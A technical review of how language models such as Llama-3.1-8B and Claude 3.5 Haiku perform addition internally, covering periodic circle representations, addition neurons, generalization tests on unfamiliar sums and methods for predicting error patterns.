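Transfers in the other direction show the sum before the model converts it to a month. Inserting the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model answer 14. September appeared as 9 or 21, depending on the question. When the model answered a month question wrongly, as with twenty months after October, the transfer still gave the correct sum in 63% of cases.

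Overall, transfers from months gave the expected number in just over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large, such as 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model does not represent the hundreds in these tasks because the tasks never require them. The periods they found (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) explain the error, since they all divide 100 and so 14 and 114 occupy the same point on every circle.

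The weekday results are weaker evidence for base-10 addition than the results for months or hours, where the obvious numbering worked. For weekdays, the transfers worked only if the researchers counted Monday as 5, while steering worked best when they counted Saturday as 0. They chose both numberings after looking at the results, and they acknowledge that they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

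### Steering the sum around its circles

The transfers move whole subspaces, which could contain more than the sum's position on the circles. For a more specific test, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary addition to read the sine and cosine of the sum for each period T. They then used the probe directions to write a new sum n′ into the other tasks:

h_new = h + (α·r·sin(2πn′/T) − s)·w_sin + (α·r·cos(2πn′/T) − c)·w_cos

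Here s and c are the probes' readings of the current sine and cosine, r is the current distance from the centre of the circle, and w_sin and w_cos are the probe directions. With α = 1, the edit would move the point around the circle without changing its distance from the centre. For "four months after March", changing the represented sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June.

On average, steering moved the model's answers to the intended targets in all four tasks, although the researchers had trained the probes on addition alone. But they used α = 10, which places the point ten times as far from the centre as usual. Results also varied a lot between questions, with steering working for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failing on "three months after January".

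Swapping the learned subspaces worked without this amplification, so the circles probably don't contain everything that later layers use. The original sum may remain in other directions, or later layers may read slightly different directions from those the probes found. In either case, a tenfold signal could outweigh the original sum. The experiment shows that the circles influence the answer in several tasks, but not that they control it at their normal size.

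### The 28 addition neurons

Feucht and colleagues next looked for neurons in the layer-18 MLP that write mainly into the subspace of the result. For a neuron with output vector d and a subspace with perpendicular unit directions R, they calculated the share of the vector's length that lies in the subspace:

ω = |R·d| / |d|

They chose a threshold of 0.4 by eye, which selected 28 neurons for addition, or about 0.2% of the MLP. The months needed 16 of these neurons and the weekdays 15. Accuracy changed as follows when the researchers set either the other neurons in this MLP or the 28 themselves to zero:

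| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept in this MLP | The 28 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% |
| Months, offsets 1–12 | 81% | 78% | 37% |
| Weekdays, offsets 1–7 | 92% | 90% | 41% |
| Hours, offsets 1–24 | 93% | 81% | 51% |

The model reuses these neurons across tasks, but they are not the whole mechanism. Without them, but with the rest of the network intact, the model still solved 24% of the additions, far above the 0.5% expected by chance.

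The neurons fall into six groups, one for each period. Each neuron is active at regular intervals of the sum and writes to the circle with the same period. *A geometric calculator*, an explainer from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, whose researchers contributed to the study, illustrates this with 6+8. On the period-5 circle, the model adds the remainders 1 and 3 to get 4. On the period-10 circle, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, which leaves a remainder of 4. The longer periods are also needed, because sums of 4 and 24 would give the same two results.

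Some individual neurons resemble entries in a table. Each of Llama's MLP neurons multiplies two quantities. In neuron 8887, one quantity detects hours that are multiples of 5, and the other detects offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Such a neuron supports one combination of remainders, and the combined output of its group points towards the remainder of the sum. On the hours task, about 17 of the 28 neurons use a separate quantity for each input in this way. Their multiplication could provide the products that the Clock needs, but on ordinary addition, both quantities in every neuron depended on a mix of the two operands.

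The circles also don't fully explain the model's answers. For "four hours after 18:00", the groups for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 all pointed to 22, but those for 50 and 100 were almost inactive. Together, the four active circles repeat every 20 numbers, so other components must distinguish 22:00 from 02:00.

### Two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic researchers traced a different way of dividing up the calculation in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the MLPs with components built from more interpretable features, followed how these features influenced one another as the model computed 36+59, and tested their account by changing the features in the original model.

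"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports two parallel pathways that a model uses to add 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the result by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60, which gives roughly 92. The other handles the last digits. Its features for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activate features for sums ending in 5. Together, the pathways give 95.

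The pathways seem fairly separate, since the interventions mostly affected one at a time. Reversing the features for the rough sizes of the operands disrupted the estimate but left the last-digit pathway intact. Reversing the feature for an operand ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, which keeps the tens digit and has the last digit of 9+9. However, reversing the feature for the operand ending in 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 we would expect from 6+6, so the effects of these edits are not fully predictable.

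The features for 6+9 also work in tasks that don't mention addition. For example, they help the model predict that volume 36 of a journal appeared in 1995, by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced them with the features for 9+9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected, because 9+9 ends in 8.

Features for particular pairs of digits look like memorised rules, but an algorithm may need them too. A simple neuron gives each operand a separate weight and adds the results, so its input is p(a,b) = f(a) + g(b), and it is active when p is positive. For any such neuron,

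p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4)

If the neuron is active for both 1+4 and 2+3, the left side is positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive, so the neuron is also active for 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which equals 5. So no single neuron of this type can detect every way of making 5 and nothing else. A model built from such neurons has to use partial rules as an intermediate step, even if the complete procedure is exact. Neurons that multiply two quantities, like those in Llama, do not have this limitation.

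### How inexact rules can give exact sums

The last digit of a sum and an estimate of its size determine the sum exactly if the estimate is off by less than 5, because numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart.

One way to guarantee this is to round each operand to the nearest multiple of 5 before adding. Each rounding error is at most 2, so the estimate is off by at most 4:

| Sum | Estimate | Nearby numbers with the right last digit | Closest to the estimate |
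|---|---|---|---|
| 36+59 | 35+60 = 95 | 85, 95, 105 | 95 |
| 47+38 | 45+40 = 85 | 75, 85, 95 | 85 |
| 47+37 | 45+35 = 80 | 74, 84, 94 | 84 |
| 42+32 | 40+30 = 70 | 64, 74, 84 | 74 |

This method works for every pair of whole numbers and never computes a carry, so it would fit the earlier finding that the units-digit neurons in Llama-3-8B pass on the digit without its carry.

Slightly coarser rules would not always give the right answer. If the model rounded each number to the nearest multiple of 10, with numbers ending in 5 rounded up, its estimate for 47+38 would be 90, which is equally far from 85 and 95. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 69 would give the right answer, 10 would give a tie, and 21 would give a wrong answer. Both versions contain the same types of rules, one for size and one for the last digit, so a researcher who inspected the rules one by one could easily overlook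 that only one version is an exact procedure.

Circles can produce the same result. If each of the six circles in Llama-3.1-8B adds cos(2π(s−c)/T) to the score of candidate c, the correct answer to 47+38 scores 6. The next-highest-scoring candidates below 100, such as 65, score 3.5. The circles with short periods separate 85 from nearby numbers, and those with long periods separate it from numbers with the same last digit.

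### When a set of rules counts as one algorithm

Researchers have described Llama-3-8B as using a bag of heuristics and the closely related Llama-3.1-8B as having a shared addition mechanism. The two models may work differently, or the descriptions may be compatible. Partial rules can form a single algorithm if they share variables and cover every case, like the ten neurons in the last-digit example. Their reuse across tasks is further evidence of a single algorithm.

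The case for shared variables is strong within each group of neurons. The period-5 neurons write to a single circle, and their individual outputs make sense only as contributions to one position on it. The transfers between months and numbers show that later layers can use a sum regardless of which task produced it. There is no particular reason to expect either result from a collection of unrelated rules.

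It is less certain that the neurons cover every input. With only the 28 neurons left in their MLP, the model failed mainly on large numbers. Feucht and colleagues describe a parity neuron for two even numbers and another for an even and an odd number. Neither seems to be active when both numbers are odd, which is true of a quarter of all pairs. The period-10 circle also determines parity, so the model may not need a separate rule for those pairs. In that case, the parity group would only strengthen a result that another group already provides.

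Reuse is weaker evidence for a single algorithm than finding a common variable, because a general rule for adding 6 and 9 would be as useful for journal volumes as for sums.

Defenders of the ensemble view can also cite features that do not fit the proposed variables. Some neurons in Llama-3-8B respond to results divisible by 8, and some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to numbers that begin with 95. Several circles also encode overlapping information about the last digit, and no mechanism seems to check that they agree. If one circle indicated 5 and another indicated 6, the model would presumably output the number with the most combined support.

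The two descriptions also concern different parts of the calculation. The bag of heuristics comes from neurons in all MLPs from layer 16 to the end of the network, while the shared mechanism is in the MLP of layer 18. If the sum is largely available after layer 18, many later neurons may only convert it into a token. A neuron in layer 31 that responds to results from 250 to 259 would be useful for this conversion, and it would look like a heuristic whether or not a single algorithm had produced the sum.

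Researchers could test this by replacing the sum after layer 18 with another and recording the activity of later neurons. If those neurons depend only on the sum, the ones for the new result should become active and those for the old result inactive, whatever the operands were. If they form an independent ensemble that works from the operands, many should continue to support the old answer. The need for tenfold steering suggests that editing only the circles would leave the change incomplete.

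In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that a language model's outputs come from coalitions of parallel mechanisms of varying reliability, and that several different coalitions may be sufficient for the same task. They compare the model to a jury whose members change every day and communicate through notes on a shared table. On this view, competence need not come from one mechanism, so they propose to judge understanding by whether a model has sound mechanisms, whether it uses them in the right situations and whether they control its output.

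The month questions support part of this argument. When Llama-3.1-8B correctly adds 20 and 10 for "twenty months after October" but names the wrong month, it has a sound mechanism for addition that does not control the answer. Judging the model only by its answer would underestimate its ability to add. The finding also shows why a single verdict about "addition" can be too coarse, since the model might add with one algorithm and convert sums to months with a collection of separate rules.

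The size and last-digit pathways could run in parallel and still form one exact algorithm rather than an ensemble of shortcuts, just as column addition is one algorithm that computes several digits. Queloz and Beckmann ask whether a model's answers deserve trust, which depends less on whether the mechanisms count as one algorithm than on whether they fail on some inputs. In the rounding example, the precision of the size estimate alone determines whether 100 pairs of last digits give correct answers or only 69. For Llama-3.1-8B, the evidence for a shared calculation of the last digit is much better than the evidence for a precise size estimate.

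## Sums outside the familiar operand range

If Llama-3.1-8B calculates last digits exactly but estimates the size of a sum roughly, it should make more mistakes as the numbers grow. An algorithm that works for all numbers should still work on sums that were not in the training data, whereas an ensemble of shortcuts should fail where none of its rules apply. *Learning to Execute* (2014) suggested testing an older type of network this way. It describes two methods that get many additions right without a proper algorithm. One adds each column and ignores the carries, and the other memorises all sums of two-digit numbers and splits longer numbers into pairs of digits. Testing on data that differ greatly from the training data should reveal both methods.

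Such tests need only the model's answers, so researchers can run them on models whose weights are secret. But a wrong answer doesn't show what went wrong.

### Four ways a sum can be unfamiliar

Studies of unfamiliar sums often combine changes that have different consequences:

- **Unseen pairs:** 47+38 is missing from the training data, but 46+38 and 47+39 are there.
- **Larger operands:** the numbers grow from around 100 to around 800, but each still fits into one token.
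- **More digits or tokens:** the numbers become longer, so the model has to read and write more pieces.
- **New notation:** the sum stays the same, but letters replace the digits, or the numbers are in another base.

An algorithm can also have limits. It may carry out the same steps on every sum but lack the precision for large numbers, or have too few layers for a long chain of carries. The predictions are therefore:

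| Change | General algorithm | Algorithm with limits | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen pairs | No effect | No effect | Errors where no rule covers the pair |
| Larger operands | No effect | Gradual decline | Uneven decline, depending on the rules |
| More digits or tokens | No effect | Decline with length, or failure beyond a fixed length | Failure at lengths that training did not cover |
| New notation | No effect | Errors in translating the symbols | Failure of all rules tied to the old symbols |

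Unseen pairs should be the most informative, because the limits of an algorithm don't affect the results. They are also the hardest to find for a large language model, whose training text may contain almost any short sum.

### Gaps inside a familiar range

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on sums of numbers from 0 to 99 but left out a square of 441 pairs centred on 50+50. Every number still appeared in other training sums. The model could answer pairs near the edge of the square but failed towards the middle. It got every test sum right when the researchers instead held out 30% of all pairs at random, and also when the sides of the square were only 10 long. Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 had similar gaps in accuracy.

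These results fit a model that relies on similar sums it has already seen. However, the models were trained on data with a gap, and a model trained on a random sample may add differently. Hu and colleagues also tried modular addition under conditions where small networks are known to learn Clock-like algorithms. Accuracy on the missing square rose late in training but stayed far below training accuracy. Whether a network learns an algorithm may therefore depend on which pairs it sees.

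The researchers then trained GPT-2 to write out each column before giving the answer. The model solved 42+43 but failed on 47+48, which requires 4+4+1 in the tens column, a step that no training example contained. It had seen 4+4 only in the units column, so its success on 42+43 suggests that it uses the same addition facts in both columns. Hu and colleagues regard the failure on 47+48 as evidence that the model doesn't use rules, but a column algorithm that looks up each step in a table would also fail if the entry for 4+4+1 were missing.

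Before this experiment, the main evidence was a correlation. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often numbers occur in GPT-J's training text and asked the model to add numbers below 100 to numbers from 1 to 50. With two worked examples in the prompt, it got 88% right overall, but its accuracy was 17 points higher for the most frequent tenth of first operands than for the least frequent tenth. The gap was 22 points when they instead counted how often the first operand occurs close to the correct answer, and 31 points by the same measure with 16 worked examples.

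The gap in accuracy between numbers that are common in the training data and numbers that are rare does not rule out a single general algorithm, even though such an algorithm should not depend on frequency. Common numbers are probably also smaller and rounder, which could make their sums easier. A single algorithm would also do worse on rare numbers if the model represented them less precisely. The gap shows that training data affects accuracy, but not at which stage of the calculation.

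### A test at 1,000

Llama-3-8B needs more than one token for numbers above 999. According to *IGC* (2025), the closely related Llama 3.1 8B splits longer numbers from left to right into groups of three digits, so 1015 becomes "101" and "5". The range that Nikankin and colleagues studied ends at 1,000, but the model's training data must contain many four-digit numbers.

A fair comparison at this boundary needs sums with similar operands and equally many carries. It also needs a control, because a carry into a new hundred or thousand may be difficult in itself. Sums around 900 can serve as the control, since their answers stay within one token:

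| Sum | Answer | Carries | Answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 438+443 | 881 | 1 | 881 |
| 462+453 | 915 | 1 | 915 |
| 478+503 | 981 | 1 | 981 |
| 512+503 | 1015 | 1 | 101, 5 |

With many sums of each type, researchers can calculate how much more accuracy falls at 1,000 than at 900:

extra drop = (accuracy just below 1,000 − accuracy just above) − (accuracy just below 900 − accuracy just above)

If the four accuracies were 97%, 96%, 97% and 71% in the order of the table, the extra drop would be 26 − 1 = 25 points.

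Two variations help locate the cause. The first is to write the answer as "1,015", which changes the tokens to "1", a comma and "015", so the last three digits stay together as they do in the operands. The second is to compare 985+312 with 1018+279. Both equal 1297 and have one carry, but 1018 is the only operand that takes two tokens. If the model fails more often on 1018+279, the problem is in processing the operand, because the answer is the same.

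| Accuracy profile | What it favours |
|---|---|
| No extra drop | A general algorithm, or an ensemble with rules on both sides |
| An extra drop that commas remove | An algorithm that has trouble aligning tokens |
| A steady decline from 800 to 1,200 | An algorithm with limited precision |
| High accuracy for some ranges of answers and low accuracy for neighbouring ones, with equal carries and tokens | An ensemble |
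| Failure on everything above 1,000, with or without commas | Neither |

The last profile could come from rules that support only single-token answers or from an algorithm that can produce only those. Good results on both sides are also ambiguous, because just 110 rules are enough to identify every result below 1,000, with a hundred for ranges of ten numbers and ten for last digits.

No study appears to have made this exact comparison. The closest is *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024), which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers. These models also group digits in threes from the left. Adding commas, which group the digits from the right, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Unusual separators such as "#" worked about as well, so the familiarity of commas can't explain the improvement. Separators that kept the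 original grouping did not help.

With numbers written without commas, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of sums right when the answer had more digits than either operand. In these sums, the digit groups in the answer cover different place values from those in the operands, as in 512+503=1015. A sharp drop in Llama-3-8B's accuracy at 1,000 would therefore be unsurprising whether the model used an algorithm or an ensemble of shortcuts.

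### Longer numbers in models trained to add

Researchers often treat failure on longer numbers as a sign of shortcuts, as *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) does explicitly. But success depends heavily on how the network receives the digits. *Position Coupling* (2024) gives digits of the same place value the same position label, so the network can easily tell which digits belong together. One-layer networks trained this way on sums of up to 10 digits worked on sums of up to 70 digits, and those trained on up to 30 digits worked on up to 200. Networks with simpler position labels, or none, did not generalise well on the same task.

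*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) reports more than 98% accuracy on 100-digit sums after training on up to 40 digits, with a suitable position encoding and data format. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) reports 98% accuracy at 100 digits for networks that write out intermediate steps, but results on long sums varied significantly with the random starting weights. If networks with the same design and training data can differ so much, one failed run is weak evidence about what the design can learn.

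Researchers have built general algorithms into some networks. *ALTA* (2024) describes a tool that turns programs into transformer weights. Its addition program got every tested sum of up to 50 digits right, but it needs N+2 layers to add numbers with N digits. The compiled network can repeat its layer as often as necessary. An ordinary network with 32 layers, running one step of this program per layer, could only add numbers of up to 30 digits, even though its algorithm would still be general.

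Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, had an AI agent write an addition procedure into two small Qwen2.5 models as extra attention heads and neurons. The agent could run the models only on numbers of up to 12 digits, but all ten resulting models answered every sum correctly on a test set that went up to 30 digits. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model was instead fine-tuned on 25,600 sums, it got 91.5% right on 1–12 digits, 13.0% on 13–20 and none on 21–30.

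Even the procedures written by the agent have a weakness. In each model, a run of five to eight neighbouring columns that each add up to 9 can cause an error. In 444,444,447 + 555,555,558, for example, a carry from the units must pass through eight such columns. This sum has only nine digits, well within the practice range, but random tests are unlikely to include one like it. Only about one in 4,000 random 30-digit sums contains a run of five such columns. Length alone is therefore a poor guide to an algorithm's limits, and a perfect score on random sums doesn't rule out such limits.

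### Swapped operands and letters for digits

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, tested 12 language models on numbers up to 2⁶⁴, which has 20 digits. They argue that if a model really grasps addition, its accuracy should never rise as numbers get longer, it should give the same answer to A+B and B+A, and it should still work when symbols replace the digits. The models failed all three tests. The researchers conclude that the models match patterns instead of following rules, but the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests.

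The researchers report that accuracy often fell at 4–6 digits and recovered at 8–10. Their detailed figures for Qwen2.5-7B show more of a plateau than a recovery, with accuracy of 99% at three digits, 79% from nine to 13 digits and 58% at 20. A real recovery could also come from tokenisation. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-rithmetic* that GPT-5 is more accurate when the number of digits is divisible by three, so that the digits split into groups of three with none left over.

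Yan and colleagues counted the operand pairs for which a model got A+B right but B+A wrong. Qwen2.5-7B did this on 7,442 of 50,000 pairs, or 15%, when it always chose its most probable answer. It got 83% of sums right overall, so if its errors in the two orders were independent, it would do this on 0.83 × 0.17 = 14% of pairs. The same calculation for Llama-3.1-8B gives 25%, and the researchers found 27%. (If their count includes failures in either direction, the expected rates would be about twice as high.) Random errors could therefore account for most of these failures.

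Repeated sampling gives better evidence. On 1,771 pairs (3.5%), Llama-3.3-70B was right in all ten samples for one operand order and wrong in all ten for the other. Independent slips can't explain this consistency, so the model treats the two orders differently on some sums.

Passing the test would not prove much either. *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that small models learned to treat A+B and B+A as equal without being able to calculate the sum.

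Models failed most severely when Yan and colleagues replaced each digit with a letter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 7.5%, and that of DeepSeek-V3, which did best on the letters, fell from 98.9% to 16.1%. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary sums raised its accuracy to 97% on digits but left it at zero on letters. These models couldn't reliably apply their skill at addition to arbitrary symbols.

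However, the new notation adds a translation task. A model that adds two ten-digit numbers by converting them to ordinary digits has to translate 20 letters into digits and then about ten digits back into letters. If it gets each translation right with probability 0.95, it gets all 30 right with probability 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21, so it would fail on about 79% of these sums even if it added perfectly.

Models trained to reason in writing lost less accuracy when letters replaced digits. When another language model graded the addition of individual columns, Llama-3.1-8B scored 20.4% on digits and 0.1% on letters, while a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning scored 45.5% and 39.6%. Correct columns did not always lead to correct answers. A Qwen model with similar training scored 33% on columns written in letters but got only 6.9% of the complete sums right.

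### Current models and written working

A model can produce a sum in one step, as Llama-3-8B does for single-token answers, or write an answer of many tokens directly, or work through the calculation before answering. Most of the experiments on neurons and circuits use the one-step case. Writing a 60-digit answer directly takes many steps, and each can use the digits already written.

Bie and colleagues asked models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for "just the answer" to sums of numbers with 1 to 100 digits. All models without a code tool became much less accurate as the numbers grew. The instruction limits only the visible answer, and some of these models may have reasoned in hidden text first, so the results do not isolate how accurately the models add without reasoning.

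Many of the errors fit a simple formula. If a sum has n columns where the carry is easy to get wrong, and the model errs on each independently with probability p, it gets the whole sum right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A 75-digit sum typically has about 15 such columns, so with p = 0.02 the model gets 74% of these sums right. A model could therefore use the same procedure on every column, get the difficult ones right 98% of the time, and still fail on about a quarter of sums this long.

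More recent models do much better when they can write out their work. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten language models 220 problems, made up of sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with up to 20 digits. Each model could write up to 32,768 tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217 problems, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. These three models made errors only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Five open-weight models solved between 149 and 199, and most of their failures came from running out of tokens. On a 1,000-digit sum, the limit leaves about 33 tokens per column, so a correct method that needs more than that can't finish.

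These scores are good evidence that the strongest models can carry out a general procedure in writing, but they provide little evidence about how a model adds 47 and 38 in one step. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning, so models may have improved at long sums without developing a better mechanism within a single step.

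A perfect score at every tested length would not prove that a procedure is general. Mohsenvand proves that if each step can read the earlier ones, no finite set of tests can establish this. The proof constructs models that look up every step correctly but also have an attention head that adds support for a wrong answer. This support grows with the length of the text and changes the answer only when the text is longer than any tested. Mohsenvand's own system avoids the problem by showing a small trained model three cells of a written calculation at a time. There are 2,446 possible views, so checking them all guarantees that the model's steps are correct for numbers of any length, provided that the surrounding software works correctly.

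### Repeating the internal test on the new sums

Accuracy on unfamiliar sums is more informative when researchers also check what happens inside the model. They can identify a mechanism on familiar sums, such as the neurons for the last digit, and then test the same neurons on the new sums without fitting anything again. The main outcomes are:

| Finding on the new sums | Interpretation |
|---|---|
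| The neurons matter and represent the right digit, but the answer is wrong | The calculation works, and another part of the process fails |
| The neurons matter but represent the wrong digit | The same mechanism runs and fails |
| Removing the neurons has little effect, while other components have become essential | Another mechanism has taken over |

The month questions in Llama-3.1-8B illustrate the first outcome, because the model could compute the right sum and still name the wrong month. If another mechanism takes over, the model might have an ensemble, or it might have two algorithms for different ranges. Researchers would also have to show that the circuits for different ranges differ more than the circuits found by repeated searches on the same sums.

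The same mechanism can also run in written working, where its failures are visible. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on sums of up to five digits and made it quote the rule for each step. It then solved 91% of nine-digit sums, compared with less than 40% for a model that wrote out the steps without the rules. When models trained this way failed, they still chose the right rule but sometimes applied it wrongly, for example by removing two digits from a list instead of one. Someone judging by accuracy alone might have concluded that the models lacked a general procedure.

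*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) describes a similar failure in pretrained models, which estimate the carry into each digit from the next column alone. This usually works for two operands but is much less reliable for more. A model that uses this method in the same way on every sum has a single inexact algorithm rather than an ensemble, even though the paper calls the method a heuristic.

When a sum reaches 1,000, the result of a test can depend on which step it examines. Llama-3-8B writes the answer to 512+503 as "101" and then "5". A researcher who tested the last-digit neurons only at the "=" sign might find that they no longer affected the answer and conclude that another mechanism had taken over, although they might just act one step later. A better test would examine the step at which the model writes the "5". The researcher could copy in the neurons' activations from 231+415, which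 makes 646, and check whether the answer changes from 1015 to 1016. If it does, the model uses the same representation of the last digit above and below 1,000.

The test should also include sums that the model gets wrong. If it answers 512+503 with 1025, and the swap changes this to 1026, the last-digit neurons still work and the error lies elsewhere. The procedures written into Qwen2.5 would be a useful check on the method. On 444,444,447 + 555,555,558, the test should show that the usual mechanism is running and has lost the carry.

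## Errors that each explanation predicts in advance

Almost any account of how a model adds would predict that it answers 47+38 with 85. An answer of 75 is more informative, because some faults easily produce it and others hardly ever do. Researchers can therefore write down which mistakes each mechanism should make before they look at the model's wrong answers. The order matters because people can explain nearly any mistake after seeing it.

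### What each fault does to the answer

If a model adds in columns and misses a carry, its answer is too low by a power of ten. For 478 + 356 = 834, it gives 824 if it misses the carry into the tens and 734 if it misses the carry into the hundreds. This error can occur only in sums that require a carry. The model might also add a carry where there shouldn't be one, which makes the answer too high.

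If a model combines a last digit with an estimate of the answer's size, a poor estimate leaves the last digit right but makes the answer wrong by a multiple of ten. When the last-digit signal is weak instead, the model may give a close but wrong answer, such as 84 or 87 for 47+38. An ensemble that lacks a rule fails in a particular region of operands, as GPT-2 did around 50+50 when Hu and colleagues left those sums out of its training.

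| Fault | Typical wrong answer | Sums that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Missed carry | 75 for 47+38 | Only those that carry |
| Invented carry | 88 for 42+36 | Only those that don't |
| Noisy size estimate | 75 or 95 for 47+38 | Any |
| Weak last-digit signal | 84 or 87 for 47+38 | Any |
| Missing rule | Depends on the remaining rules | Those in one operand region |

An answer that is ten too low could come from either a missed carry or a noisy size estimate. To tell them apart, researchers need to know the sign of the error and whether the sum requires a carry. A noisy estimate should be too high about as often as too low, whether or not the sum requires a carry.

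Some size estimates make the opposite errors from column addition. Rounding each operand to the nearest ten, for example, fails on 21 of the 100 pairs of last digits. In 15 of these, the answer is ten too high, and both operands end in 5 or more, so the sum always carries. With 46+37, the estimate is 90, which is closer to 93 than to the correct answer, 83. In the other six, the answer is ten too low, and both operands end in 4 or less, so the sum never carries.

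If the model always rounded down, it would answer ten too low whenever the last digits add up to between 6 and 14. These errors resemble missed carries, but they also occur in sums such as 43+33, which don't carry. Anyone who proposes a size estimate therefore has to specify in advance how the model makes it. A poor estimate isn't evidence for an ensemble by itself, because a set of range rules and a single calculation of the size can both be imprecise.

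### Scoring ten invented errors

A hypothetical model makes ten errors on a test in which half of the sums carry. All the numbers in the following table are invented. Each probability is the share of all errors that should be of a given kind under a given account.

| Error | Count | Missed carry | Noisy size estimate | Weak last digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 too low, sum carries | 7 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
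| 10 too low, no carry | 1 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 10 too high, sum carries | 1 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 10 too high, no carry | 0 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Off by 1 to 5 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.92 |

If the errors are independent, the likelihood of an account is the product of its probabilities, one for each error:

- missed carry: 0.90⁷ × 0.02² × 0.04 = 7.7 × 10⁻⁶
- noisy size estimate: 0.24⁹ × 0.04 = 1.1 × 10⁻⁷
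- weak last digit: 0.02⁹ × 0.92 = 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁶

The errors are about 72 times as likely under a missed carry as under a noisy size estimate. If the researchers had recorded only that nine answers were off by ten, each of those errors would have had a probability of 0.96 under both explanations, and the ratio would have been 1.

Exceptions count heavily against a strict account. Each missed-carry error multiplies the ratio by 0.90/0.24 = 3.75, and each other error of ten divides it by 12. With five missed-carry errors and four exceptions, the ratio would be 28 to 1 in favour of the noisy estimate, even though most of the errors of ten would look like missed carries. The ratio also depends on the small probabilities assigned to exceptions. If the researchers had allowed 0.01 instead of 0.02 for each kind of exception, and 0.93 instead of 0.90 for the main error, the original ratio of 72 would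 have been 23.

A missing rule makes predictions about where errors occur, so it needs a separate calculation. Suppose the account states that 80% of errors will fall in a region containing 10% of the sums, and six of ten errors do. Compared with errors spread evenly over all sums, the ratio is

(0.8/0.1)⁶ × (0.2/0.9)⁴ ≈ 640

If the researchers chose the region from ten candidates after seeing the errors, they have to average over all ten, which reduces the ratio to about 64. If they drew an irregular boundary around the errors, they would have to average over so many possible regions that little evidence would remain.

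### Working out a small network's mistakes

*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) is an early attempt to derive failures from a mechanism. Quirke and Barez trained a one-layer network with three attention heads to add five-digit numbers. The network writes the highest digit first, so it has to account for a carry before it reaches the column that produces the carry.

According to the analysis, the network calculates each middle digit from three columns. It adds the two digits in that digit's own column, then adds 1 if the next column to the right sums to 10 or more. It also adds 1 if that next column sums to 9 and the one beyond it sums to 10 or more. This is enough for 45+55. In 1,445+2,555, however, the carry from the units has to pass through two columns that each sum to 9. The thousands digit depends only on those two columns and its own, so the network adds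 no carry to it. The pseudocode therefore gives 3,000 instead of 4,000, and 0 instead of 1,000 for 445+555.

The predicted answer is exactly 1,000 too low whenever a carry from the units passes through both of these columns, which happens in about one random sum in 220. Quirke and Barez found high and unstable loss on such cascades and low loss on simple cases like 45+55. A second network, trained with a different random seed and optimisation method, had the same weakness. They report the loss but not the wrong answers, so their results confirm which sums fail but not the size or sign of the errors.

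### Looking ahead by one digit

*The Lookahead Limitation* derives similar predictions for pretrained models from their one-column estimate of each carry. Under the proposed rule, if the digits in the next column add up to t, and c_max is the largest carry that could reach it from further right, the model chooses at random between

⌊t/10⌋ and ⌊(t + c_max)/10⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With two operands, c_max is 1. In 147+293 the tens digits add up to 13, so both values are 1 and the first digit is certain. In 147+255 they add up to 9, so the first digit could be 3 or 4 and the model has to pick one. More operands allow larger carries, so the rule's predicted accuracy on the first digit falls from 97.4% with two operands to 87.8% with four and 54.0% with eleven.

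The researchers tested this on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit per token. With one worked example in the prompt, accuracy followed the predicted decline well, although the models did somewhat worse than predicted on sums of eight or more numbers. The more specific test used five sets of 100 sums of two numbers. Accuracy on the first digit was:

| Type of sum | Example | Rule | Mistral | Gemma |
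|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231+124 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only the units carry | 236+125 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| The tens carry by themselves | 252+163 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Tens make 9, units carry | 246+155 | 50% | 77% | 81% |
| Tens make 9, units don't carry | 256+142 | 50% | 71% | 86% |

The failures occurred where the rule predicts, but much less often than it predicts. A biased guess can't explain the difference. If a model ignored the units, guessing "carry" more often would raise its accuracy in the fourth row and lower it by the same amount in the fifth, so the two figures would always add up to 100%. They add up to 148% for Mistral and 167% for Gemma, so both models must use some information from the units.

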